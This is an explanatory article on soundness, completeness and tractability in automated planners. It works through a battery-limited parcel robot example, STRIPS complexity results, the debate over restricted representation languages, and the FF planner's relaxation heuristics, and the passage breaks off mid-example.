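# Soundness, completeness and tractability in planners for autonomous systems, and when soundness is given up

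## What do soundness, completeness and tractability mean for a planner?

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, is the study of how to choose and order actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a starting state and a goal, and looks for actions that lead from the start to the goal. NASA's Deep Space One probe carried a planner in 1999, and engineers have since built others for museum guide robots and underwater vehicles.

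Planning is one part of deliberation, which *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) describes as deciding which actions to undertake and how to perform them. A robot's planner is usually the top layer of its software. An executive layer below it breaks the plan into simpler steps and reacts when one of them fails, and a functional layer below that runs the sensors and motors. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) describes this "three layer" design.

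A planner's domain model describes the possible states of the world, the actions, and what each action requires and changes. The same program can plan for parcel robots and satellites if someone supplies a domain model for each. Dependability research, which studies when people can justifiably trust a system, calls components that choose actions "decisional mechanisms" and divides them into knowledge and an inference procedure that uses it. In a planner, the domain model makes up most of the knowledge, and the search for a plan is the inference. A flaw in either part can make the robot do the same wrong thing, even if the other part is perfect.

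### A robot, a parcel and two units of battery

Take a robot that works in three rooms in a line, A, B and C. Its battery holds two units, and each move to a neighbouring room uses one. A charger in C fills the battery. The robot starts in A with a full battery and a parcel on the floor beside it, and the goal is to have the parcel in C and the robot back in A. The robot can move, pick the parcel up, put it down and, in C, charge.

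Seven actions achieve the goal: pick up the parcel, move to B, move to C, put the parcel down, charge, move to B, move to A. Charging before putting the parcel down also works. The robot gets home with an empty battery, which the goal as written allows.

Suppose a planner ignores battery use to save effort. It returns six actions, the same as above but without the charging. The fifth, the move out of C, needs a unit of battery that the robot no longer has, so the robot stops in C beside a charger that the plan does not use. Someone could still rescue it with a new plan. If it had run out of battery in A with the parcel undelivered, it would be in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

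Now suppose a planner stays within the battery's limit but never considers charging. It finds that the robot can reach C and deliver the parcel but can't get back, and that none of the other actions it considers help. It wrongly reports that no plan exists.

*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines the standard state model, which has five parts: a finite set *S* of states, an initial state *s*₀, a set *G* of goal states, a finite set *A* of actions, and a function *δ* that gives the state *δ*(*s*, *a*) resulting from action *a* in state *s*. If an action has requirements, we can leave *δ*(*s*, *a*) undefined when *s* doesn't meet them. In the parcel problem, a state consists of the robot's room (three options), the battery level (three) and the parcel's place (one of three floors, or the gripper), which makes 36 states. The robot can reach 18 of them from the start.

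A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. One runs it on paper by computing *s*₁ = *δ*(*s*₀, *a*₁), then *s*₂ = *δ*(*s*₁, *a*₂), and so on. The plan is a solution if every one of these steps has a defined result and the last state, *s*ₙ, lies in *G*. With that in hand:

- A planner is sound if every plan it returns as a solution is one.
- A planner is complete if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner returns one after finitely many steps.
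- A planner is tractable if some polynomial in the size of the problem bounds the time and memory it needs.

"Size" in the last definition means the length of the problem's description, and the number of states can grow far faster than that length. If the robot has ten parcels instead of one and can carry any number at once, the description grows by a few lines, but the number of states grows from 36 to more than nine million.

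The planner that ignores the battery is unsound, and the planner that never considers charging is incomplete. In *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* (1995), Hanks and Weld describe a planning loop short enough to show which parts of a program determine these two properties. The loop keeps a collection of unfinished plans, which at first holds one plan containing only the start and the goal. In each round, the loop removes a plan from the collection and, if the plan has no flaws, returns it as the solution. Otherwise, it picks one flaw and adds a new plan to the collection for every possible way of repairing it. A flaw is either a requirement that no step yet meets, or a requirement that one step meets but another might undo. If the collection is ever empty, the loop returns failure.

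The planner is sound because it tests each plan for flaws just before returning it. It is complete because it puts every repaired version of a plan back in the collection and never leaves a plan there untouched forever. In the parcel problem, the move out of C requires charge in the battery. The battery starts full, but the outward moves drain it, and the only repair is to insert a charging step. If the list of repairs left out charging, the loop would never produce a plan, so the planner would be incomplete. It would be unsound if the test for flaws ignored the battery, because it would then return the six-action plan as finished.

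Hanks and Weld prove that their full algorithm, which adapts old plans to new problems, is sound and complete, and that it never considers the same adaptation twice. These properties don't make it tractable, and they cite complexity arguments that planning from first principles takes time exponential in the size of the problem.

### A plan, "no plan exists", or no answer yet

A planner may return a plan, report that no plan exists, or not yet have given an answer. Soundness, completeness and tractability apply differently to these outcomes.

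A planner is sound if every plan it returns solves the problem as modelled. Soundness guarantees nothing more. A planner that never returns a plan is still sound, because it never returns a wrong one. Completeness gives no further reason to trust a particular plan.

The literature has two definitions of soundness, and they give different results for a planner that wrongly reports that no plan exists. Hanks and Weld define soundness over plans, meaning that the output plan is certain to satisfy the goal. By that definition the planner that never considers charging is sound, because it returned no plan that could be wrong. Lussier and colleagues define soundness over conclusions, all of which must be true under the system's assumptions. By their definition the same planner is unsound as well as incomplete, because its conclusion that no plan exists is false. The definition over plans is the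 usual one in planning and the one to use here. Under it, soundness doesn't protect against a false report that no plan exists; only completeness does. A complete planner always finds a plan for a solvable problem, so if it stops and reports that there is none, the report is correct.

An incomplete planner can avoid falsely reporting that no plan exists by reporting only that its search ended without finding one. The history of Fast Downward, a widely used open-source planner, suggests that this difference matters. In *Newbe question about searches*, Trappmann (2021), a user of the program, asked what the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" meant, since other searches had solved the same problem. He guessed correctly that it meant only that this particular search, with those particular options, had found no solution.

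The developers had already separated the cases in the numerical codes that the program passes to other software. In *Revise exit status from search*, rpgoldman (2012) had pointed out that a script calling the planner could not easily tell an exhausted search from a crash. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* accordingly lists one code for a problem that is provably unsolvable, another for a search that ended without a solution, and others for running out of time or memory. The developers turned to the printed message later. In February 2026 they took up a request by gabi (2026), in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, for the program to determine whether its current settings make it complete. One of them noted during that work that the old message was incorrect for incomplete settings. The proposed replacements were "no solution exists", for searches that can prove it, and "terminated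 without finding a solution", for the rest.

They also proposed a third message for searches with a cost limit, stating that no solution exists within the limit. simon (2026), in *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not*, later called such an answer correct but, in some cases, less informative than it could be. In the parcel problem, "No plan of six actions or fewer exists" is true, but a user who gives up after reading it will miss the plan with seven.

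Some problems have no plan. If the goal is changed so that the robot must end up in A with at least one unit of battery left, none of the 18 reachable states is a goal state, because the trip home from the charger always uses both units. A planner that checks all 18 states has proved that no plan exists. Large problems have too many states to check, and proving that they have no plan has become a speciality with its own methods. It had its own competition in 2016, with entries such as *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence*.

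While a planner is still running, a user can't tell whether it is about to find a plan or never will. Completeness guarantees that it will eventually find a plan if one exists, but sets no time limit. If no plan exists, completeness as defined above doesn't guarantee that the planner will stop; Hanks and Weld's loop may keep adding steps to hopeless plans indefinitely. With finitely many states and enough memory to record the ones already seen, however, a search can always stop.

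Tractability is the criterion that limits planning time, but it does so indirectly, because it concerns how that time grows with the size of the problem. A planner with exponential worst-case time will still handle 18 states almost instantly, while a polynomial bound such as the tenth power of the problem's size may be useless to a vehicle that has to brake within a second.

### A correct plan need not be a good one

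A sound planner can return an inefficient plan. After charging in C, the robot could drive to B, return to C, charge again and only then go home. All ten actions in this plan are possible and the goal holds at the end, so a sound planner may return it. An optimal planner must return the most efficient solution, which here has seven actions.

This was also part of Trappmann's problem. The best plan he got had 112 steps. He had no reason to call it wrong, but he knew that solutions with fewer than 80 steps existed. Whoever executes a plan may well want to know which guarantee it has. In a discussion opened by jendrik (2013), a Fast Downward developer suggested that the program should also signal whether a returned plan is certain to be optimal. The developers closed the discussion in 2021 without plans to pursue it.

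The unsound plan with six actions is cheaper than the optimum. A plan that looks better than the best possible one has skipped something.

### Correct according to what?

Every definition so far refers to the domain model, not the building the robot drives around in. If the person who wrote the model forgot the battery, a sound and complete planner will correctly return the six-action plan, because in that model each action is possible and the goal holds at the end. The robot will still stop in C, because its real battery runs out there.

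The plan is the same as the one from the planner that ignored the battery, and it strands the robot in the same way, but this time the inference is sound and the domain model is wrong. The earlier planner had a correct model, so checking its plan step by step against that model reveals the error at the fifth action. The same check finds nothing wrong here because it uses the planner's own model, which omits the battery. Finding this error requires comparing the model with the robot.

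Completeness depends on the model in the same way. If the model had included the battery but omitted the charger, a complete planner would correctly prove that no plan works in the model, even though one would work in the actual building.

Models nearly always fail like this to some degree. The usual formal model assumes, among other things, that every action has exactly one predictable result. *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* acknowledge that most real environments break the assumptions, so predictions will contain errors. The slides treat this as acceptable if the errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That condition is sensible, but it depends on the world and the task, so no proof about the planner can establish it. *Fault tolerant planning*, later work from the Toulouse laboratory, accepts that even intensive testing cannot guarantee the removal of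 every fault from such software, and looks for ways to tolerate the faults that remain in planning models and heuristics.

A richer model can represent some of the uncertainty. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (Carreno, Petillot and Petrick, 2022) describes planning for an underwater vehicle that must make sure two valves on an offshore installation are closed, without knowing beforehand whether they are open. The vehicle may also have to recharge from a surface vessel that waits at different places at different times, so the battery problem arises in realistic missions too. Because the right action depends on what the vehicle finds, the plan is a tree that branches wherever the vehicle inspects a valve. For such a plan, soundness means that every branch reaches the goal. This guarantee covers only the possibilities that the modellers included, so it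 covers a valve jammed half-way only if they included that case.

### What the Toulouse papers say designers give up

In a 2004 paper, Lussier and colleagues apply the three criteria to decisional mechanisms in general, including planners. They judge that searching through states and planning with constraints are usually sound and complete, and that neural networks are not. They consider tractability often impossible because of computational complexity. They conclude that designers sometimes sacrifice soundness and completeness for efficiency, for example by using heuristics.

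A heuristic is an estimate or rule of thumb used to decide where a search looks first or what it leaves out. In a 2005 paper, the group instead emphasized that designers often give up completeness, and warned that using heuristics may mean losing correctness too.

The two statements are compatible, but they suggest different failures. If designers give up soundness as readily as completeness, an engineer should be as suspicious of a planner's plans as of its reports that no plan exists. If completeness usually goes first, the plans deserve more trust. The 2004 remark is a single sentence without a worked case, so it doesn't establish how often designers give up either property.

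For planners built like Hanks and Weld's loop, the 2005 emphasis seems more accurate. In the parcel problem, testing a finished plan means stepping through seven actions, while guaranteeing that the planner will find a plan may mean examining every state. Dropping the test would therefore save very little time, but dropping part of the search could save a great deal.

Soundness and completeness also depend on what the heuristic does. If it only decides which of the 18 states to examine first, the planner keeps both properties, since it will eventually examine the others. If the heuristic leaves out charging because charging rarely helps, the planner loses completeness, but every plan it returns is still correct. The planner can return a wrong plan only if the shortcut changes the test itself, as when a planner solves an easier problem without the battery and presents the result as an answer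 to the real one.

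## Why can a general planner not have all three?

A world described by *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open or a valve is closed, has 2ⁿ possible states, because each added fact doubles the number. Sixty facts might describe a small building with a few rooms, doors and parcels. A planner that examined a million states per second would need about 36,500 years to examine all the possible states of that building.

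Having this many states doesn't by itself make a planning problem hard. Suppose the sixty facts are light switches that a robot can flip in any order, and the goal is to have them all on. There are just as many states as before, but a planner can deal with the switches one at a time and finish almost at once. To show that planning is hard in general, we would have to prove that no planner can find a shortcut like this in every problem, and that proof needs an exact language for stating planning problems.

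### A planning problem that runs a computer program

Planning problems are usually written in STRIPS, a language named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner from 1971. Bylander (1994) studied a simple version of it in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. In this version, a problem consists of a list of facts, the facts true at the start, the facts the goal requires, and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true or false before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

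Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time.

Bylander showed that planning belongs to PSPACE by relying on the fact that deciding whether a plan exists can take much less memory than storing the plan. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, but that may still be far too many to store. To find out whether the robot can get from one state to another in at most 1,024 steps, a program can try every possible state as the halfway point and check whether each half can be done in at most 512 steps. It splits each half in the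 same way until it reaches single steps, and it only has to remember about *n* halfway points at a time. The method needs little memory, but it takes far too long to be practical. With sixty facts, the number of single-step checks in the worst case has more than a thousand digits.

The other half of the proof shows that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. It uses the Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape of squares that each hold a symbol, a head over one square, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine in mode *q* that reads 0 might write 1, move one square to the right and switch to mode *r*. Any computation that needs only polynomial memory can run on such a machine with a tape of polynomial length.

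Bylander describes the machine with planning facts. The fact in(3, 0) means that square 3 holds the symbol 0, and at(3, *q*) means that the head is over square 3 and the machine is in mode *q*. A third kind of fact, do(3, *q*, 0), marks that the machine is halfway through applying the rule. Three planning actions then carry out the rule at square 3:

1. If at(3, *q*) and in(3, 0) are true, make do(3, *q*, 0) true and at(3, *q*) false.
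2. If do(3, *q*, 0) and in(3, 0) are true, make in(3, 1) true and in(3, 0) false.
3. If do(3, *q*, 0) and in(3, 1) are true, make at(4, *r*) true and do(3, *q*, 0) false.

Afterwards square 3 holds a 1, the head is over square 4 and the machine is in mode *r*, as the rule requires. The starting state describes the tape with its input. The goal is a single fact, "accept", and the actions that make it true become possible only once the machine has stopped with the answer yes. So the planning problem has a plan if and only if the machine answers yes. The translation is also short enough, since a machine with 20 rules and 1,000 squares becomes a planning problem with 60,000 actions, plus a few for accepting.

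*Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) presents a version of Bylander's proof with one action per rule and square instead of three. Bylander used three to limit each action to two preconditions and two effects, which proves that planning is just as hard with actions that small.

In these problems the planner never has a real choice, because a deterministic machine has at most one possible next step. But the sequence of steps may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general way to tell where it ends without following it.

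Suppose someone had a sound, complete and tractable planner for STRIPS. They could solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into a planning problem, running the planner up to its polynomial time bound, and checking whether it returned a plan. Every problem in PSPACE would then be in P, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Helmert and Röger state that no polynomial algorithm for planning exists unless P = PSPACE. Complexity theorists usually assume that the two classes differ, but Bylander points out that nobody has proved it.

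The theorem applies to every kind of planner, including hierarchical planners and planners that adapt old cases, because it is about the planning problem rather than any method of solving it. It is also a worst-case result. On the usual assumption, no planner can be fast on all STRIPS problems, but individual problems can still be easy, as the sixty light switches are.

### How the difficulty changes with the language

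Planning that is too hard in general may become easier when actions can do less. In *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian worked out how hard it is to tell whether a plan exists under various restrictions, and combined their results with earlier ones by Bylander. They compared listing every action separately, as in "move from A to B", with writing one action with variables, as in "move from *x* to *y*".

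| What the actions may do | Every action listed separately | Actions with variables |
|---|---|---|
| Make facts true or false | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Only make facts true, but may require a fact to be false | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only make facts true, and only require facts to be true | Polynomial | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with at most one precondition per action | NLOGSPACE-complete (easier still) | PSPACE-complete |

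NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. The classes with EXP in their names allow exponential time or memory. Computer scientists have proved that the complete problems in these classes can't be solved in polynomial time, so the top three entries on the right don't depend on any unproved assumption.

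Variables make planning harder because they shorten descriptions, so one line can stand for an enormous number of separate actions. If the actions are fixed in advance, a program can write out all the individual cases in polynomial time, which brings the problem back to the level of the middle column. A robot's designers often do fix its actions, but Erol and colleagues also show that planning with some fixed sets of actions is still PSPACE-complete.

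In the middle column, the big reductions in difficulty come from not letting actions make facts false. In the parcel problem, a robot that moved to B would also still be in A, and its battery would never drain. A planner can solve such a problem by applying every possible action until nothing new becomes true, then checking whether the goal is among the true facts. Many planners solve this easier problem to guide their search in the real one.

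If an action may still require a fact to be false, the problem is NP-complete even though plans are short. A fact that becomes true stays true, so a plan needs at most *n* actions, but a wrong choice is permanent. Bylander shows that the problem is this hard by encoding a standard logic puzzle, which is to set each variable to "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions holds. Choosing "true" for a variable blocks the action that would choose "false". The planner can therefore run into dead ends, and no known method of avoiding them all is always fast.

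Bylander also tried limiting the number of preconditions and effects. One of the few useful cases solvable in polynomial time lets each action have only one effect but any number of preconditions, as long as they only require facts to be true. It covers a version of the blocks world, the classic exercise of restacking toy blocks, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Erol and colleagues point out that this version does not let the robot move a block directly from one stack to another. When they add direct moves back as combinations of two simple moves, finding some plan still takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest one becomes NP-complete.

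Few robot actions meet these limits. To pick up a parcel in A, the robot must be in A and the parcel must be on the floor there. Afterwards the parcel is in the gripper and no longer on the floor. This action has two preconditions and two effects, which Bylander showed with his Turing machine construction to be enough for PSPACE-completeness. Planning for one parcel in three rooms is still easy, but a language that allows this action can also express the hard problems.

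Planning can be PSPACE-complete with even smaller actions. Bylander had speculated that planning would be easier if actions had one effect and a small fixed number of preconditions, but Jonsson and others showed in 2014 that it is already PSPACE-complete with two preconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026) that planning with one precondition and one effect is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, but that its exact difficulty is still unknown. They are investigating whether such actions can ever force exponentially long plans. With six facts, a plan could in principle need 63 actions, but a two-week computation showed that 39 is the most any solvable problem of this kind needs.

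Realistic features make planning harder. Helmert and Röger list planning as complete for doubly exponential time when actions have uncertain results that the planner can only partly observe. For example, an underwater vehicle may have to inspect a valve to learn whether it is open. If the model includes numbers, such as litres of fuel, planning is undecidable in most variations, which means that no program can always tell whether a plan exists. A planner can still be sound and complete if it can list and check the action sequences one by one, but it may never stop when no plan exists.

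### Easy to promise, impossible to deliver

So far the question has been whether a plan exists, but a robot needs the plan itself. Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* that generating a plan can be intractable even when deciding whether one exists is tractable.

The example works like a row of *n* switches, all off at the start. The robot can flip switch 1 at any time. It can flip any later switch only if the one just before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. The goal is to have the last switch on and the rest off. With three switches, the robot needs seven actions, flipping 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. In general, *n* switches take 2ⁿ − 1 actions, so each extra switch roughly doubles the length of the plan. For sixty switches, a planner that wrote down a million actions per second would need the same 36,500 years as before, even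 if it spent no time choosing the actions.

Yet a program can tell in almost no time whether the goal is possible. Switch 1 can always be set to whatever position another switch requires, so it can never prevent a solution, and the program can delete it from the problem. Switch 2 then becomes the free one, and so on, until the program has its answer after at most *n* deletions. Jonsson and Bäckström prove that this works for a whole class of problems in which the facts don't depend on one another in a circle and each fact meets one of a few further conditions.

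A complete planner must return a plan for every solvable problem, and some solvable STRIPS problems have no plan of polynomial length. So no complete planner for STRIPS that writes out its plans action by action can be tractable as defined here, even if P = PSPACE.

Measuring a planner's time against the size of the problem alone arguably penalizes it for problems that need long plans. Jonsson and Bäckström suggest a looser standard that lets the time grow with both the size of the problem and the length of the plan. For their class of problems, they give a sound and complete planner that meets this standard. The planner can usually output the beginning of the plan before it has finished the rest, so the robot could start work early. The quick test for whether a plan exists matters here, because without it the robot might carry out a thousand actions before learning that the goal was impossible.

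### The worst case is not the usual case

The theory's hardest problems may matter little to engineers if solving them takes plans with a billion billion steps, since no one wants a delivery robot to follow a plan that long.

In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) cite Helmert to note that most of the problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or even polynomial, and that many planners work well on them. They find it unsurprising that many researchers feel complexity theory has failed to produce useful results for planning. STRIPS can simulate any computer with polynomial memory, but people who write domain models are rarely trying to do that.

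They propose a different measure, in which the user sets a maximum plan length and that length counts towards the size of the problem. A request for a plan of up to 1,000 steps is then at least 1,000 symbols long, so a problem no longer counts as hard just because its plans are very long. Under this measure, planning is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete, provided that a single step is easy to check.

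Even under this less demanding measure, a planner that was sound, complete and tractable would prove that P = NP, which almost nobody expects. Choosing among actions is still hard when some choices lead to dead ends, as happens in ordinary missions. However, hard cases may be rare. Bylander mentions evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only in narrow ranges, and his own result that most STRIPS problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution.

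An engineer can't tell from any of this which kind of problem will come next. Bäckström and Jonsson also write that nobody has found a general way to capture the easier application problems by restricting the language. A planner's good record on test problems is evidence of how it will perform on similar problems, but it doesn't guarantee success on a mission in which, say, two robots block each other in a corridor for the first time.

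### Four ways out

The same conflict appears wherever programs draw conclusions from stored knowledge. *Efficient Reasoning*, by Greiner, Darken and Santoso, surveys it for logic and probability, and counts planners among the programs concerned. Its ideal system would give all the correct answers and only those, make them as specific as possible, let people express any fact and any question, and be fast. The paper calls this "provably impossible". A general planner, too, needs a language that can express every problem. So a designer can give up any of four things: the generality of the language, speed in the worst case, completeness or soundness.

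A planner can be sound, complete and tractable if its designer restricts the language used to describe problems. If the parcel robot only needed a route from one room to another, its states would be the rooms, and a program could find the shortest route in polynomial time, even in a very large building. But that program could not plan parcel deliveries or take the robot's battery into account.

A planner can keep the full language, soundness and completeness if its users accept occasional very long runs. This is reasonable when people can wait, as when engineers plan a week of satellite observations in advance. It works less well for a robot waiting in a corridor for a plan, and if the robot has a deadline, stopping the search early to meet it makes the planner incomplete.

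A planner that gives up completeness leaves part of the search undone, for example by examining only a fixed number of states. All the plans it returns can still be correct, but it will miss some that exist.

The last option is to give up soundness, like the planner that ignored the battery. In STRIPS, this gains nothing on its own. If a fast planner returned a correct plan for every solvable problem and an invalid plan for the rest, a second program could simulate each plan and reject the invalid ones. This check is quick because it steps through the plan only once, so the combination would be sound, complete and tractable, which is impossible. A fast unsound planner must therefore fail on some solvable problems as well. It may also return a wrong plan where a sound but incomplete planner would return nothing.

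The argument depends on checks being fast, and they aren't always. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if deciding whether a single action is possible is as hard as STRIPS planning itself. Suppose the action is to carry a long shelf through a doorway. Working out whether the shelf fits at some angle may take an elaborate geometric calculation. A planner that replaces the calculation with a rough estimate may save a lot of time, but in this case it does give up soundness.

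### Should critical systems use a restricted language?

The best-known argument for restricting the language comes from knowledge representation, the study of how programs store facts and draw conclusions from them. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) compares two users of a program that answers questions by logical proof. A mathematician working on an open problem may be happy to wait months for an answer, but a robot may need to know whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, before it can act. If the robot gets stuck on a small but logically difficult question and a person has to rescue it, something is wrong with the design.

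They accept that the robot might do well on average, but say that nobody can describe what an average case is. Since the robot cannot control the reasoning program after sending it a query, they want the program's answers and its use of time and memory to be dependable. In a later version of the argument, they say that good average speed is not enough for life-or-death applications.

They find other remedies inadequate. Faster computers and better proof methods help, but guarantee nothing. A program could stop after a fixed time and answer "unknown", which they regard as much less serious than answering "yes" when the truth is "no", and better than never answering. But they object that the answers would then depend on the details of a particular program as well as on the facts, so people could hardly specify in advance what it would answer. If the language is restricted instead, the program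 can work out exactly what follows from the facts it holds.

A slight restriction on a language can be enough to make reasoning in it tractable. Levesque and Brachman define a small language for describing categories, such as people whose friends are all doctors, and ask whether one category always includes another. A program can decide this in time proportional to the square of the size of the descriptions. Adding a way to narrow a relation, say from "friend" to "male friend", makes the question as hard as deciding whether a statement in propositional logic is always true, for which nobody expects a polynomial-time method. Small additions can also make planning much harder, such as allowing actions to make facts false as well as true.

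Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, reply that such restrictions destroy the generality of the system they were supposed to serve. Some of the languages couldn't express "or", so they couldn't define a legally employable person as someone of working age who is either a citizen or a legal immigrant. They also couldn't express "not", so they couldn't define unemployment. When a group tried to rebuild a medical diagnosis program in one of these languages, the system could classify fewer than a third of the concepts. Users had to invent their own workarounds for the rest, and two teams that had been able to share software ended up with incompatible workarounds.

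They also question the emphasis on the worst case. Whatever response time a system guarantees, some critical application needs a faster one. Users can also interrupt a program that takes too long, so they see the concern that a robot might get stuck as a reason to make the program interruptible, not to restrict its language.

Their deeper objection is that soundness, completeness and worst-case time are the wrong measures. They propose expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a completed delivery is worth 1, no delivery 0, and a stranded robot −*L*. A sound but incomplete planner that finds a plan in 90% of cases scores 0.9. An unsound planner that always returns a plan, but strands the robot 5% of the time, scores 0.95 − 0.05*L*. The unsound planner is better only if *L* is less than 1. If *L* is 20, it scores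 −0.05, which is worse than the 0 scored by leaving the robot in its dock.

For planners in general, Doyle and Patil have the stronger case. Bylander agrees with them that restricting a general planner enough to ensure polynomial time would no doubt destroy its generality. The restrictions that guarantee polynomial time exclude batteries, grippers and nearly everything else that a robot's actions change. But Bylander adds that abandoning restricted languages "is no solution", since robots still have to reason quickly. He expects researchers to find many special kinds of planning problem, each with its own fast method, and to build these into general planners.

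The two sides also disagree less than their argument suggests. Levesque and Brachman conclude that no language is best and that each is a different compromise. Doyle and Patil accept that exceptionally critical applications need special design criteria, but object to imposing those criteria on everything else. One robot can combine both approaches. The part that decides whether to brake can use a very small language with a guaranteed response time, while the part that plans the day's deliveries uses a rich one and sometimes takes too long.

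Where I think the reply is weakest is interruption. *(A robot needs something safe to do afterwards.)*

A vehicle in traffic or an aircraft in flight keeps moving while its planner restarts. Interrupting a slow planner therefore helps only if designers have prepared an action that is safe at that moment.

Expected utility has a similar limit. Doyle and Patil respond to the complaint about unknown averages by proposing that people estimate them from experience and revise the estimates over time. A firm that has made ten thousand deliveries can do this for delays and missed plans. It will have much less data on an accident that happens once in a million runs, and the result in the example above depends heavily on the probability and cost of such failures. A spacecraft that lands only once may have no record to estimate from, but engineers can still prove before launch that its planner is sound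 with respect to its model.

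## What is lost when a planner gives up completeness?

Designers who want a faster planner but still need correct plans usually prune the search. A heuristic that only reorders the search prunes nothing, so the planner stays sound, and usually complete, even if the heuristic always puts the most useful state last. In the parcel problem, the planner would at worst examine all 18 reachable states before finding the plan.

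This depends on the planner recording the states it has seen, and on the number of possible states being finite. Without a record, a bad heuristic could make the planner keep adding trips between B and C forever, with a charge each time. A record doesn't help if the domain model also includes the metres driven, because then every trip leads to a new state.

A planner gives up completeness when it permanently excludes part of the search space. It may prune actions that look unpromising, commit to a choice without ever backtracking, or stop at a fixed limit. The plans it does return are still correct.

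### An invalid plan with a useful length

Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving an easier problem, the delete relaxation, in which actions never make facts false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, write an action as three sets of facts: *pre*, which it requires; *add*, which it makes true; and *del*, which it makes false. Carrying out the action in a state *S* that contains *pre* gives the new state (*S* ∪ *add*) \ *del*. The relaxation empties every *del* set, so the new state is *S* ∪ *add*.

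The relaxed parcel problem takes only four actions: pick up the parcel, move to B, move to C, and put the parcel down. Charging and the trip home are unnecessary because "the robot is in A" stays true from the start.

As an answer to the real problem, this plan is wrong, since it leaves the robot in C with an empty battery. But the planner doesn't return it. It only counts the actions and uses the number, four, as an estimate of how far the start is from the goal. Here is the same estimate at each point of the real seven-action plan:

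| Last action | Actions still needed | Relaxed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 7 | 4 |
| Pick up the parcel | 6 | 3 |
| Move to B | 5 | 3 |
| Move to C | 4 | 4 |
| Put the parcel down | 3 | 3 |
| Charge | 2 | 2 |
| Move to B | 1 | 1 |
| Move to A | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is too low at first and exact from C onwards. It goes up when the robot arrives in C, because the battery is then empty and the robot has to charge even in the relaxed problem.

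The error can be larger than this. Katz, Hoffmann and Domshlak (2013), in *Red-Black Relaxed Plan Heuristics*, describe a one-handed robot in a corridor of seven squares. It has to unlock the middle square with one key and bring a second key back from the far end. The real plan takes 17 steps. The relaxed plan takes 10, because the relaxed robot can pick up the second key without putting down the first, and can drop the second key at the start without going back there. They reduce the error by letting only some facts stay true after an action should have made them false. If the robot's position and its hand behave normally, the estimate for this example is exactly 17.

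The relaxation can also show that the goal can't be reached from a state. As long as actions only require facts to be true, extra true facts can't block them, so any plan that works in the real problem also works in the relaxed one. A relaxed plan doesn't guarantee a real one, but if the relaxed problem has no plan, the real one has none either. For example, if the robot drives to B and straight back to A, its battery is empty and the charger is two rooms away. No relaxed plan exists from there, so a planner can discard that state without losing completeness.

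### How FF commits early and searches completely later

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, short for Fast-Forward, outperformed every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000. To find a relaxed plan, FF builds layers of facts. Layer 0 holds the facts that are true now, and each later layer adds the facts that some action could make true given the previous layer. In the parcel problem, "parcel in the gripper" and "robot in B" first appear in layer 1, "robot in C" in layer 2 and "parcel in C" in layer 3, which completes the goal.

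FF then works backwards from the goal and picks one action for each fact it needs. It never has to backtrack, because relaxed actions can't undo one another's effects, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. Finding the shortest relaxed plan would be NP-hard, so FF uses a reasonably short one.

FF uses the estimates in a search that Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing:

1. Begin at the starting state and compute its estimate.
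2. Examine all states one action away, then all states two actions away, and so on, until one has a strictly lower estimate than the current state.
3. Add the actions that lead there to the plan, forget the alternatives, and repeat step 2 from the new state.
4. Return the plan when the estimate reaches zero. If step 2 runs out of new states, fail.

In the parcel problem, picking up the parcel lowers the estimate from four to three, so FF commits to that action. No state within the next three actions has an estimate below three. The estimate falls to two after four actions, when the robot has moved to B, moved to C, put the parcel down and charged. FF adds all four actions to the plan together. Two more rounds, of one move each, complete the plan.

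To save more time, FF examines only "helpful" actions during this search. An action is helpful if the robot can carry it out now and it makes true at least one fact that the relaxed plan needs in layer 1. When the robot is in A holding the parcel, it could put the parcel down or move to B. The relaxed plan needs "robot in B" in layer 1, so FF considers only the move.

Enforced hill-climbing can fail if it commits to an action that the robot can't undo. For example, suppose the robot has three units of battery and no charger, and must clean the floor in A and finish in C. It can vacuum, which takes one action and uses two units, or unfold a brush and sweep, which takes two actions and uses one unit. The shortest relaxed plan is to vacuum, move to B and move to C, so the estimate is three actions.

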